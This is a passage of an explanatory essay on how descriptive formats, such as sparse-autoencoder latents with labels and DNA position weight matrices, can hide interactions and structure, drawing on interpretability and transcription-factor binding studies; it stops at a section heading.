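# How the format used to describe features limits what interpretability can find

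## What is a descriptive format for a feature?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a neural network learns and how it arrives at its outputs. Engineers write a language model's training procedure, but training sets the model's billions of internal numbers, which have no labels. Researchers therefore search a trained model for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents internally, such as a passage being about a famous bridge or a line of code containing a bug. A large model may represent millions of features, too many to study in full detail, so researchers summarize each one in the same fixed form, called a descriptive format. Two formats are common for language models. One is a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers. The other is a set of text excerpts with certain words highlighted and a short label on top.

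Any descriptive format carries assumptions about the thing it describes. Genomics researchers argued for a long time over one such format, the position weight matrix, a table that scores each letter of a DNA binding site separately and adds up the scores. Similarly, when researchers report that a language model's features are simple and separate, the simplicity may come from the model or from the format they used to describe the features.

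### Activations, features and latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer adds something to the list. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small network then transforms the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the list at any layer as the sum of the starting list and everything the layers have added so far. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Because attention brings in information from other tokens, the activation for "bank" can differ between a sentence about loans and one about a river.

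Reading an activation one number at a time, or, loosely, one neuron at a time, mostly fails. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than its activations have numbers, so features have to share numbers. Researchers therefore look for patterns across all the numbers in an activation.

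Interpretability researchers need a definition of a feature that does not depend on where they find it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function that takes a text and returns a number, for instance 1 if the text is a question and 0 if it is not. The value depends only on the text, so a feature can exist without any model. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) ties features to a model by defining them as the properties of its input that the model extracts and uses for its predictions.

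The linear representation hypothesis connects such properties to activations. It assigns each feature a direction, which is a fixed vector with as many entries as the activation, and holds that an activation is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the feature's strength in the text. Many features fit this description, but some have curved shapes and do not. The hypothesis is attractive partly because linear features are easy to work with. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can detect a linear feature with a projection and manipulate it by adding a vector.

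A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding the directions when nobody knows them in advance. It is a small network that takes an activation x, converts it into a long list of strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds x from that list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time one of Anthropic's production models. The rebuilt activation is

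x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

where b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction, and each f(x) is a strength that the SAE computes as

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ).

The product eᵢ · x measures how far x points along eᵢ, another learned vector. c is a constant, and the maximum turns negative results into zero. Training keeps two quantities small: the squared distance between x and x̂, and a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. Every direction is scaled to length one.

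The penalty shortens the list and also affects which directions are on it. For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), the offset is zero, and three directions are available: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with strengths that sum to 7, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a sum of 5. The penalty favours the single combined direction, whether or not the model treats the two components as separate things.

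Each unit of an SAE, with its strength and direction, is called a latent. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. No latent represents the remainder, x − x̂. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies this remainder directly.

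A latent is only a candidate feature. The SAE produces it, and it may or may not match a property the model uses. Papers use these terms differently. Templeton and colleagues call the units themselves features, while *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, uses "feature" for the value of a unit and "concept" for the property in the text. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) reserves "feature" for what the model operates on and "latent" for what the SAE has learned. This distinction is useful because most disputes about formats concern the differences between the two.

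### One latent, from its direction to its label

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with public SAEs, to repeat some of Anthropic's work. The SAEs have about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers, eight times the number of values in an activation. One is latent 9463 in layer 18.

Described as a direction, this latent is a list of about 4,000 numbers. Nobody can tell what the latent represents by reading them, but a researcher can compare them with another latent's direction or use them to steer the model, which means changing an activation along the direction to see how the output changes. Ronge and colleagues gave the model the opening "My favorite drink is", and it continued with margaritas and mojitos. When they amplified the latent, it continued with coffee instead.

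To learn what a latent responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages where the latent is most active. They display these as token highlights, excerpts in which colour or brackets mark the active tokens. On a paragraph about a café, latent 9463 was active on words such as "espresso" and "coffee". A fragment of the display would look like this: *the timeless ritual that makes «coffee» not just a beverage*. Tokens more closely related to coffee had stronger highlights, but some coffee terms, including "portafilter" and "crema", had no highlight.

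Small display decisions affect how much of a latent's behaviour a reader sees. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) starts from the records of Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, and keeps at most 12 excerpts per latent. Each excerpt contains the token with the highest strength and up to 18 tokens on either side. Markers surround that token and any stretch of text that reaches 60 percent of its strength, so a token at half the peak strength looks the same as a token at zero.

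The label comes last. Because there are thousands or millions of latents, researchers have a language model write the labels, a practice called automated interpretation, and then test how well each label predicts the latent's activity on other text. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a common method in which the labelling model receives top excerpts as pairs of tokens and strengths, with the strengths scaled, for example, from 0 to 10. The instructions in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) ask for short fragments instead of full sentences, and warn that latents which promote a particular next word often make sense only with the text around the highlight. For latent 9463, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote "mentions of coffee and related terms", six words in place of about 4,000 numbers.

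The labelling model in this pipeline is given highlights, which show where a latent is active, but no evidence of how steering with the latent's direction changes the output. When steering results agree with the label, they therefore give it real support. For example, Templeton and colleagues had a latent whose strongest excerpts were essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed its strength at ten times its usual maximum in unrelated conversations, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge.

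### Additive descriptions and interactions

A description is additive if each part has the same effect whatever the other parts are. The SAE formula is additive because each latent contributes its strength times its direction, whichever other latents are active.

An interaction is the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. Suppose that two features, A and B, influence some measured output, such as a model's preference for a particular next word:

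| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| **A absent** | 0 | 1 |
| **A present** | 1 | 4 |

A alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and so does B alone. If their effects added up, the output with both present would be 2. It is 4, so the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2.

Now suppose a researcher has only an additive format and fits it to all four cells by least squares. The best fit has a starting value of −0.5 and an effect of 2 for each feature, which gives −0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5. Every cell is off by only 0.5, so the fit looks good. But A's actual effect is 1 without B and 3 with B, and the fitted value of 2 is the average of the two. An additive format cannot represent this difference because it gives each feature a single effect.

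Interactions also depend on the scale of measurement. Outputs of 1, 2, 2 and 4 have an interaction of 1, but their base-2 logarithms, 0, 1, 1 and 2, have an interaction of 0. A claim that two features do or do not interact therefore means little unless it specifies the scale.

The SAE formula describes an activation at one layer. It does not describe how earlier layers produced that activation or what later layers do with it, so a model can combine features in non-additive ways and still have activations that are simple sums. The additive picture does suggest that latents should combine predictably. In an example from Bolik and colleagues, if latents behave like independent items in a bag, "yellow shovel" should keep the latents of "shovel" and gain those of "yellow". Wide enough SAEs came close to this on synthetic data, but not on natural phrases.

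### Three ways a format can limit findings

A format may be unable to express a structure, may express it only in fragments, or may keep the information where a reader will not see it. To see how these differ, suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven points on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday.

A single direction cannot express the circle because it gives each activation one strength, and strengths fall on a line. A line can hold the days in order, but it places Sunday and Monday far apart, and more data will not change that. Likewise, the additive fit to the table above has only a starting value and two effects, so it cannot express the interaction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) raises a broader problem. SAEs decompose the activations that enter and leave a network's mechanisms, but a list of latents does not describe the mechanisms themselves,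 which lie in the network's parameters and nonlinear steps.

Several latents can represent the circle, though in fragments. An SAE could use one latent for each day and reconstruct all seven points. The seven latents would be accurate, but no entry would record that they belong together. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models SAE training in a similar way, as a choice of how many latents to allocate to each feature, where one feature may have several dimensions. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which a feature for punctuation marks splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. An SAE can also fragment structure by merging features. If colour and shape often occur together, it may learn a latent for "red triangle"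 instead of one for red and one for triangle, which is the same trade-off that the penalty produced with (3, 4). Similarly, adding an entry for "A and B together", with an effect of 2, would make the description match the two-by-two table exactly, but a reader would then have to notice that three entries describe two features.

Hidden information is different because the researcher already has it. The angles between the seven weekday directions might well show which days are adjacent, but someone who reads seven labels will not compute angles. Ronge and colleagues found an actual case in layer 29 of Llama, where a latent labeled "references to coffee" is also active on "coffin". It seems to respond to the letters "coff". The activation strengths included this pattern, but the label left it out. When they suppressed the latent and prompted the model with a funeral scene, the model stopped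 writing "coffin" and used words like "casket" instead.

These limits need different remedies. Structure that a format cannot express requires a different format, while fragments require a way to group entries afterward. Hidden information may require only a better display, which is by far the easiest fix.

Every format for describing features discards something, and a summary of 34 million latents has to be short to be useful. The loss matters more or less depending on its size, whether it is systematic and whether anyone notices it. People can disagree about its size, as they do over the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which is also weakly active on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, so the latent's name gives a false sense of security.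 Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest activity has the most impact on the model's behaviour, and that rounding very weak activity down to zero barely harms the reconstruction. If they are right, the name leaves out many of the cases where the latent is active but little of its effect on the model.

Systematic losses are worse than their size suggests. A larger sample can make up for random omissions, but not for a format that omits the same kind of thing every time, such as interactions. Researchers using that format will get the same answer from one model after another, and the agreement will look like confirmation. Whether anyone notices a loss depends a good deal on where it occurs. Researchers routinely report an SAE's reconstruction error, but Ronge and colleagues noticed the coffin example because the word happened to be in their sample text.

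## Was the position weight matrix good enough for DNA?

The position weight matrix (PWM), which summarizes the short DNA sequences a particular protein binds, is an additive format like the SAE formula. *Modeling the specificity of protein-DNA interactions* (Stormo, 2013) dates its introduction to 1982. Laboratories can measure a protein's binding to every short sequence, so genomics researchers can check a PWM against the binding it summarizes, which is rarely possible for a feature in a language model. Even with such data, they disagreed for years about whether the format was hiding interactions between positions.

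### How a PWM scores a sequence

DNA is a string of chemical letters, each of which is A, C, G or T. A transcription factor is a protein that attaches to particular stretches of DNA, usually 6 to 12 letters long, and helps switch genes on or off. The stretches a given factor binds are not identical, but they share a pattern, called a motif. Biologists want a compact summary of the motif to search a genome for likely binding sites and predict which mutations will weaken them.

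The usual way to build a PWM is to line up known binding sites and count how often each letter occurs at each position. Lavezzo, Lauretto and colleagues (2024), in *Position Weight Matrix or Acyclic Probabilistic Finite Automaton*, define the score of letter b at position j as

W(b, j) = log₂( p(b, j) / q(b) )

where p(b, j) is the letter's frequency at that position among the known sites, adjusted slightly so that it is never zero, and q(b) is a background frequency, typically the letter's frequency in the whole genome. A sequence's score is the sum of the scores of its letters. Any sequence that scores above a chosen threshold counts as a predicted binding site.

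Lecture slides from the University of Washington give a real example, a matrix for the TATA box, which is a six-letter motif near the start of many genes. The slides multiply each score by 10 and round it:

| Position | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | −36 | −15 | −13 | 17 |
| **2** | 19 | −36 | −46 | −31 |
| **3** | 1 | −8 | −6 | 8 |
| **4** | 12 | −9 | −7 | −9 |
| **5** | 10 | −3 | −9 | −6 |
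| **6** | −46 | −31 | −46 | 19 |

T occurs at position 1 in 79 percent of the sites, so its score there is 10 × log₂(0.79 / 0.25), or about 17. To search the sequence ACTATAATCG, a program slides the matrix along it one letter at a time. The window TATAAT scores 17 + 19 + 8 + 12 + 10 + 19 = 85. The window that starts one letter earlier, CTATAA, scores −90.

Researchers often describe this model as position-independent, meaning that each position within a motif contributes independently of the others. An A at position 2 is worth 19 whatever letters surround it. Its position in the motif still matters, since an A at position 6 is worth −46. The motif's location in the genome may also matter to the cell, but the PWM has no information about that.

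The same kind of table can hold energies instead of log frequencies. Ruan and Stormo (2017), in *Inherent limitations of probabilistic models for protein-DNA binding specificity*, write the energy with which a protein binds an m-letter sequence S as a sum with one term for each position:

E(S) = ε₁(s₁) + ε₂(s₂) + … + εₘ(sₘ)

Lower energy means tighter binding. The affinity, K, is e⁻ᴱ, so adding energies is the same as multiplying affinities. If [T] is the concentration of free protein, the probability that the protein occupies the site is

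P = K[T] / (K[T] + 1).

The energy table and the log-frequency table are identical under some simplifying assumptions. Many researchers have treated them as interchangeable, but the difference between them turned out to matter.

### What a PWM cannot express

Suppose a protein binds the two-letter sequences AA and TT equally well, but does not bind AT or TA. In its binding sites, each position is A half the time and T half the time. With a background frequency of 0.25, each A or T scores log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1, so AA, TT, AT and TA all score 2.

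Better numbers would not fix this. In any PWM,

score(AA) + score(TT) = score(AT) + score(TA)

because both sides add up the same four table entries. A PWM can therefore never score AA and TT above both AT and TA. The difference between the two sides is the interaction from the two-by-two table in the previous section, and an additive format sets it to zero.

In exchange, a PWM is compact. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible ten-letter sequences. Zhao and Stormo, in *Quantitative analysis demonstrates most transcription factors require only simple models of specificity* (2011), point out that an additive model predicts the binding energies of all of them from only 31 parameters. Each position needs three, because only the differences between its four letters matter, and one more sets the overall level. A dinucleotide model, which adds interactions between neighbouring letters, needs 3 ×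 3 = 9 extra parameters for each of the nine neighbouring pairs. Its total of 112 is still far below a million, but the model has no terms for interactions between letters further apart.

There is also a physical reason to expect additivity. A transcription factor recognizes DNA largely by matching chemical groups along the grooves of the double helix. Changing one letter mostly alters nearby groups, so its effect on the binding energy should be mostly local too. Zhao and Stormo accepted that departures from strict independence are common, but claimed that they are usually small compared with the independent contributions.

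An earlier comparison, in Barash, Elidan and colleagues' 2003 paper *Modeling Dependencies in Protein-DNA Binding Sites*, had suggested otherwise. For each of 95 transcription factors with at least 20 known sites, they fitted a PWM and several richer models to 90 percent of the sites, then checked how much probability each model gave to the remaining 10 percent. The best richer model beat the PWM for 69 factors, and the gain was statistically significant for 51. The PWM did better for 12, never significantly. Comparing the PWM with the best of several models somewhat favours the richer models, but one type, a mixture of two PWMs, by itself beat the single PWM for 59 factors, 36 of them significantly.

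One of their examples is a plant protein with 49 known sites. Positions 5 and 6 were closely linked. When position 5 was T, position 6 was usually G, and otherwise it was usually C. The PWM treats each position separately, so position 5 looked uninformative and position 6 only weakly informative. Someone reading only the PWM would have concluded that position 5 hardly mattered for binding. A model that included the link gave the held-out sites about 2.8 times as much probability on average as the PWM did.

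### The 104 mouse transcription factors

With a few dozen known sites per protein, researchers had difficulty telling real interactions from chance. A newer technique, the protein binding microarray, produced far more data. It uses a slide of DNA spots that together contain every possible ten-letter sequence. Researchers wash a protein over the slide, add a fluorescent antibody that sticks to the protein, and measure the brightness of each spot.

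In *Diversity and complexity in DNA recognition by transcription factors* (2009), Badis, Berger and colleagues used these arrays to study 104 mouse transcription factors from 22 structural classes. They tested each protein on two arrays with different sets of spots and calculated a score for every eight-letter sequence from the brightness of the spots. Their program built a main PWM for each protein, then looked for a secondary motif in the strongly bound sequences that this PWM did not explain. They found clear secondary motifs for 41 of the 104 proteins.

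In 19 of these, the letters at different positions depended strongly on one another. One protein, estrogen-related receptor alpha, bound CAAGGTCA and AGGGGTCA but not CAGGGTCA or CGGGGTCA. An additive table has trouble representing this pattern. AGGGGTCA and CGGGGTCA differ only in their first letter, so the table has to score A above C at position 1. It must then score AAAGGTCA above CAAGGTCA, even though CAAGGTCA is one of the protein's two preferred sequences.

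The Myb protein preferred AACCGTCA and AACTGCCA, which differ at positions 4 and 6. Position 5 is G in both, so a model that includes interactions only between neighbouring positions cannot link the two changes. Another protein, Jundm2, bound two half-sites with a gap of variable length. At least 16 proteins seemed to combine these kinds of effects, and at least five seemed to recognize DNA in entirely different ways, perhaps by changing shape.

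Badis and colleagues also asked how many PWMs each protein needed. They used regression to choose and weight PWMs from several programs, fitting it to one array and testing it on the other. For 89 of the 104 proteins, a combination predicted binding better than the best single PWM. This is weaker evidence of complexity than the 41 secondary motifs. *Evaluation of PBM-derived TF motif models for genomic scans*, a thesis chapter by a member of the team, acknowledges that some of the chosen PWMs did not represent distinct binding preferences. They covered different subsets of the same data, so several could be fragments of one pattern that no program had fitted well.

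The team checked whether a protein with one long motif might wrongly appear to have two short ones. They simulated array data for 100 motifs, each 14 letters long, and ran their program on the data. It recovered the planted motif 97 percent of the time. In about 41 percent of cases it also produced something that technically qualified as a secondary motif, but most of these were too weak or too similar to the main motif to count. Only ten could have been mistaken for an interaction between positions, and the team's criteria would have excluded at least eight of them. The team also confirmed in gel experiments that six of the real proteins bound sequences from their secondary motifs.

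These checks did not cover every way a program can go wrong. The simulation dealt specifically with long motifs, and the thesis chapter itself raises the concern that single PWMs might perform worse than combinations simply because the programs that fitted them were poor.

### A better fit with the same format

Zhao and Stormo's main objection was that the PWMs may have been poorly fitted. Badis and colleagues had used three methods to build PWMs, and each beat the others on some proteins. So none of the methods could have found the best PWM every time, and the failure of a badly fitted PWM is not evidence against PWMs in general.

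They also argued that the eight-letter scores were distorted, because a spot's brightness depends on the background signal, where the binding site lies in the spot's DNA and the letters around it. Their program, BEEML-PBM, first estimates the background and position effects. It then uses weighted regression to fit an additive energy model to the brightness of all the spots, calculating how likely the protein is to bind each spot's whole sequence. The result is still a PWM with the same number of parameters as before.

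Zhao and Stormo tested this by fitting a PWM to one array and using it to predict the other. For the protein Plagl1, the PWM from Badis and colleagues explained 47 percent of the variance (R² = 0.47), while Zhao and Stormo's explained 91 percent. The two matrices also looked different, so anyone who had used the original to describe what Plagl1 binds would have got the motif wrong. For all 104 proteins, the refitted PWM predicted the second array better than the original main PWM did.

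R² by itself is hard to interpret here, because two arrays never agree perfectly even when they measure the same protein. Suppose the measurements on one array account for 80 percent of the variance on the other. A model with an R² of 0.76 then explains 95 percent of the reproducible variation, and most of what it misses is noise. By Zhao and Stormo's version of this measure, a single PWM per protein explained more than 90 percent of the reproducible variation for all but 7 of the 41 proteins with reported secondary motifs. The measure is approximate, since some PWMs appeared to explain more than 100 percent, which Zhao and Stormo attributed to different protein concentrations in the two experiments.

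They also had an answer to the gel experiments. The refitted PWMs were usually shorter than the originals. For the protein Foxj3, the refitted motif was AAACA, while Badis and colleagues had tested GTAAACAA for the main motif and CAAAACAA for the secondary one. Both sequences contain AAACA, so a single motif could explain why the protein bound both.

Zhao and Stormo concluded that widespread secondary preferences were "not supported by the data". This is convincing for the 41 proteins as a group, since a better fit of the same format to the same data gave much better predictions. It is less convincing as evidence that interactions are absent. The additive fit to the two-by-two table in the previous section explains 89 percent of the variance but misses that A's effect is three times as large when B is present. A PWM that explains 90 percent of the reproducible variation could miss something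 similar.

The simple model clearly failed for a few proteins. Hnf4a binds sequences containing GGTCA, as related proteins do, but it also binds sequences containing GGTCCA, which has an extra C. Zhao and Stormo agreed that a single PWM was insufficient for it. A later study, *Identification of a binding motif specific to HNF4* (2012), compared the human version of this protein with two close relatives on arrays and found a motif specific to it, CAAAGTCCA, which also ends in GTCCA.

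Morris, Bulyk and Hughes (2011), three of the scientists behind the original study, replied to Zhao and Stormo's letter in the same journal issue. They titled their reply *Jury remains out on simple models of transcription factor specificity*.

The next large comparison, *Evaluation of methods for modeling transcription factor sequence specificity* (Weirauch, Cote and colleagues, 2013), had authors from both sides, including Zhao as well as Morris, Bulyk and Hughes. It tested 26 algorithms on array data for 66 mouse transcription factors. PWMs from the best algorithms did about as well as more complex models for most factors, and fell short for fewer than 10 percent. The results also raised the possibility that some of the extra parameters in dinucleotide models were fitting noise in the arrays.

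That figure is close to what Zhao and Stormo found. Seven failures out of 104 proteins would be about 7 percent, assuming that the matrix worked for the proteins without secondary motifs. It is much lower than the 41 or 89 out of 104 that Badis and colleagues reported, but the matrix still failed for some proteins, such as Hnf4a.

### Interactions that come from the measurement scale

Besides the problems with fitting, a PWM can go wrong if it is built from how often the protein occupies each site. Ruan and Stormo showed that this can happen even when binding energies are perfectly additive and the data contain no noise.

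Take a site with two positions that matter, where the preferred letter at either one makes the affinity ten times higher. If the protein concentration is 1 in matching units, the occupancy formula gives:

| Preferred letters | Affinity | Energy | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both** | 100 | −4.6 | 0.99 |
| **First only** | 10 | −2.3 | 0.91 |
| **Second only** | 10 | −2.3 | 0.91 |
| **Neither** | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

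The energies add exactly, because each preferred letter lowers the energy by 2.3 whether or not the other is present. But the first preferred letter raises occupancy from 0.50 to 0.91, while the second raises it only to 0.99. By the formula from the previous section, the interaction in occupancy is 0.99 − 0.91 − 0.91 + 0.50 = −0.33. Taking logarithms, as a PWM does, still leaves an interaction, because the first letter multiplies occupancy by 1.8 and the second by only 1.09.

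Saturation causes this interaction, because increasing the affinity of a site that is already occupied nearly all the time can barely raise its occupancy. At a much lower concentration, the protein would rarely occupy even the best site, occupancy would be almost proportional to affinity, and the interaction in the logarithms would nearly vanish. Using the logarithm of the odds of occupancy, P / (1 − P), removes the interaction at any concentration. In this example, the odds are 100, 10, 10 and 1, the same as the affinities, and their logarithms add up exactly.

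Saturation also changes the matrix. Suppose that the four sequences are equally common in a test tube and a researcher builds a PWM by counting letters in the sites that the protein occupies. At very low protein concentration, the preferred letter makes up 91 percent of the letters at each position, but at the concentration in the table it makes up only 57 percent. Both matrices describe the same protein in the same format, but the second makes it look far less selective.

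Ruan and Stormo simulated proteins that bind eight-letter sites. In one example, changing the C at position 7 to an A lowered the occupancy of the best site, TGGTAACG, from 0.95 to 0.79. The same change in TGGCAACG lowered it from 0.62 to 0.23. The change alters the binding energy by exactly the same amount in both sites, but measured by occupancy, its effect appears to depend on the letter at position 4.

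The PWM was less accurate at ranking the strongest binding sites, which include the functional ones. Ruan and Stormo built a PWM by counting letters in the top 1 percent of sites, much as researchers do with a list of known regulatory sites. It ranked the full set of sequences well, with a squared rank correlation of 0.984, but the figure fell to 0.840 within the top 1 percent. Most sequences in a genome bind the protein weakly, so a good overall score doesn't show that the PWM orders the strong sites well.

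Their remedy keeps the additive format but fills the matrix with energies instead of frequencies. The matrix has the same number of entries, but they do not depend on the protein's concentration, and a separate formula converts the energies into occupancies. Ruan and Stormo note that this additive energy model performed best overall in the comparison by Weirauch and colleagues. BEEML-PBM models occupancy explicitly, which may explain part of its advantage, but Zhao and Stormo did not separate this effect from that of their corrections for background and position.

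### Did richer models do better?

Researchers still built richer models, including those who had defended the PWM. In 2012, Zhao, Stormo and colleagues published a binding energy model with terms for interactions between positions. In *Comparison of discriminative motif optimization using matrix and DNA shape-based models* (2018), Ruan and Stormo described the independence assumption as an approximation, "often a good one but sometimes poor".

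One argument for richer models is that they can use DNA that a PWM would leave out. Siddharthan (2010), in *Dinucleotide Weight Matrices for Predicting Transcription Factor Binding Sites*, scored neighbouring pairs of letters instead of single letters. In most cases, predictions improved significantly when the matrix extended about ten letters beyond each end of the usual motif. Single letters in these flanking regions showed no strong pattern, so a researcher using a PWM would have had little reason to include them.

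Lavezzo and colleagues tried to predict which proteins need a richer model than a PWM. They compared PWMs with a model in which each letter's probability can depend on the letters before it. In a small invented example, the letter after CA is almost always T. After CA, the richer model gives T a probability of 0.96 and C 0.01, while the PWM gives both 0.49 because it averages over every context.

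The researchers compared the two models on 1,106 samples of binding sites. In about 70 percent, the models performed similarly, so the researchers recommended the PWM because it is simpler. In the rest, the richer model did clearly better. The two positions in most pairs were nearly independent, but in a few pairs they depended strongly on each other. An average over all positions would hide those few strong dependencies.

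The 30 percent figure is less solid than it sounds because it depends partly on the software used to find binding sites. Experiments in cells usually locate a site only to within a few hundred letters, so researchers use a program to pick out the exact site. Lavezzo and colleagues applied several programs to the same experiments and treated each result as a separate sample, so their 1,106 samples come from 475 datasets. When the program allowed for dependencies, the samples contained more of them and the richer model did better. When the program assumed independence, the two models performed about the same. The choice of format had already affected which sites were in the data, and testing a PWM on sites chosen with a PWM is easier than testing it on everything the protein binds.

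A more recent comparison found little benefit from neighbouring pairs. In *Ultra-fast variant effect prediction using biophysical transcription factor binding models*, Hosseini, Balci and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict how natural genetic differences between people change protein binding in living cells. They took 278 transcription factors for which a public database has both a PWM and a dinucleotide model, but evaluated their predictions on only ten sets of genetic variants, each from experiments on one protein. They calculated how much each variant changed each motif's score, then fitted a regression that combined the changes.

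Dinucleotide models generally did worse than PWMs. They did better only on the variant sets for STAT1 and BRD4, which all the methods predicted poorly, and only with one way of scaling the scores. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that dinucleotide models may be harder to estimate because they have more parameters, and that better data could change the result.

In their main tests, which used PWMs alone, the scale of the scores made more difference. A simple method subtracts one DNA version's PWM score from the other's. This treats a change between two low scores like an equal change between two high ones, even though neither low score implies much binding. Hosseini and colleagues first converted each score to a value between 0 and 1, as a rough estimate of the probability of binding, and then subtracted. Their conversion gave the best PWM predictions in 8 of the 10 variant sets, and plain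 subtraction gave the worst in 8.

The PWM predictions were all modest, with correlations no higher than 0.5. A large neural network trained to predict binding from DNA reached only 0.65 at best, and Hosseini and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to noise in the data. When even the best correlation is that low, small benefits from interactions would be hard to see. The data also reflect influences from outside the motif. For the protein IKZF1, the regression did not use IKZF1's own motif and relied most on the motif of another protein, RUNX1. In cells, proteins help or hinder one another's binding, and terms for neighbouring letters do not capture that.

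### Telling form, fitting and scale apart

Different problems can make a single PWM look inadequate, as it often did in the original data on the mouse proteins. For Plagl1, the PWM was poorly fitted, and a better estimate of the same kind of matrix nearly doubled the variance explained. In Ruan and Stormo's simulation, the apparent interaction involving the C-to-A change was due to the measurement scale and disappeared in energy units. For Hnf4a, the format itself was too limited, because a single PWM still failed after a better fit.

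Researchers can often tell whether a mismatch comes from the measurement scale or from the PWM's additive form by checking how the sites rank. Saturation compresses differences between strong sites, but a site with higher affinity still has higher occupancy at any given concentration. If a protein binds both AA and TT more strongly than either AT or TA, no order-preserving change of scale can make a PWM fit, because a PWM must score at least one of AT and TA at least as high as the lower-scoring of AA and TT. When an interaction changes only the size of an effect, as in the table of occupancies, a different scale may remove it. Noise can also change the ranking, so researchers need to confirm the ranking in a repeat experiment.

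A bad fit is harder to rule out, since a better algorithm might always exist. Zhao and Stormo's result is a good reason to try one before adopting a richer format, especially when different programs produce different matrices from the same data. A richer format can compensate for a bad fit, as the combinations of several PWMs probably did for many of the 89 proteins, and the improvement then looks like a discovery about the protein.

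The answer also depends on how success is measured. For a survey of many proteins, a format that falls short for fewer than 10 percent of them is a reasonable default. This is probably why the PWM is still widely used, including for motifs that researchers extract from neural networks. But the average is little help to someone studying Hnf4a. Badis and colleagues examined where this protein binds in living cells and found its secondary motif enriched even in regions that lacked the main one. A search with only the main PWM would miss sites in those regions.

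## What do motif summaries miss in neural networks trained on DNA?

Many researchers now predict protein binding with neural networks, which don't have to score each letter independently as a position weight matrix (PWM) does. A network can respond to pairs of letters, to the distance between two motifs or to the surrounding DNA. But researchers usually summarize what a network has learned as a list of motifs, each written as a PWM or a similar table. These tables add up a separate score for each letter, although the network may not combine letters additively.

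### Reading one motif from each filter

Most networks for DNA begin with a convolutional layer of filters, which are small tables of learned numbers that score a sequence the way a PWM does. Later layers combine the scores of all the filters and can learn interactions.

Because a filter looks so much like a PWM, the simplest way to interpret a network is to read one motif from each filter. Researchers collect the short sequences that activate a filter most strongly and build a PWM from them. This works if each filter has learned one motif and no two filters share one, but ordinary training does not ensure either. For example, a network could recognize TGACTCA with one filter for TGAC, another for TCA, and a later layer that detects when the two are side by side. The researcher would then find two fragments, with no sign that they belong together.

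Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021) write in *Global importance analysis* that a network's architecture and training procedure strongly affect whether its filters look like motifs. Two networks that predict equally well may therefore produce different lists of motifs.

### How TF-MoDISco builds a motif

*Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) describes TF-MoDISco, a program that finds motifs from importance scores instead of individual filters. The scores estimate how much each letter in a sequence contributed to the network's output. Every filter affects the output, so a motif that several filters share still shows up as one run of important letters.

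A simple importance score for letter b at position p is

importance(b, p) = w(b, p) × x(b, p)

where x is 1 if the letter is present and 0 if it is not, and w is the gradient, meaning the rate at which the output changes as x changes. The program also uses the values of w for absent letters, because they indicate which letters the network would have favoured there.

Next, the program looks for short segments with high scores. It adds up the scores in a sliding window and compares the totals with those from, for example, shuffled sequences. By default it keeps between 3 and 20 percent of the windows. It takes the highest-scoring window, extends it on both sides to make a segment, discards windows that overlap the segment by more than half, and repeats.

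The program then uses a clustering algorithm to group similar segments. Ordinary correlation is a poor measure of similarity here because a single large score can dominate it. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a segment with scores (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1). It correlates more strongly with a segment that matches only the 4 and is zero elsewhere than with one that matches the other six scores but has a zero in place of the 4. TF-MoDISco instead divides the total overlap between the scores by their combined size, which gives a similarity of 4/11 for the first segment and 7/11 for the second.

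Finally, the program lines up the segments in each group and averages their scores at each position. It also trims the edges, merges motifs that are nearly the same and breaks up groups of fewer than 30 segments. Segments from a broken-up group join another motif if they are similar enough to it.

The result has the same shape as a PWM, and researchers use it similarly. *JASPAR 2026*, the latest release of a public motif database, includes 353 patterns for 240 human transcription factors that were found this way. Its curators used TF-MoDISco to extract the patterns from BPNet models, neural networks that predict binding at every letter of a sequence. *ChromBPNet*, which applies a related network to measurements of how accessible DNA is to proteins, reduced what the network had learned to between 41 and 60 motifs for each of five human cell lines.

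### What the averaging removes

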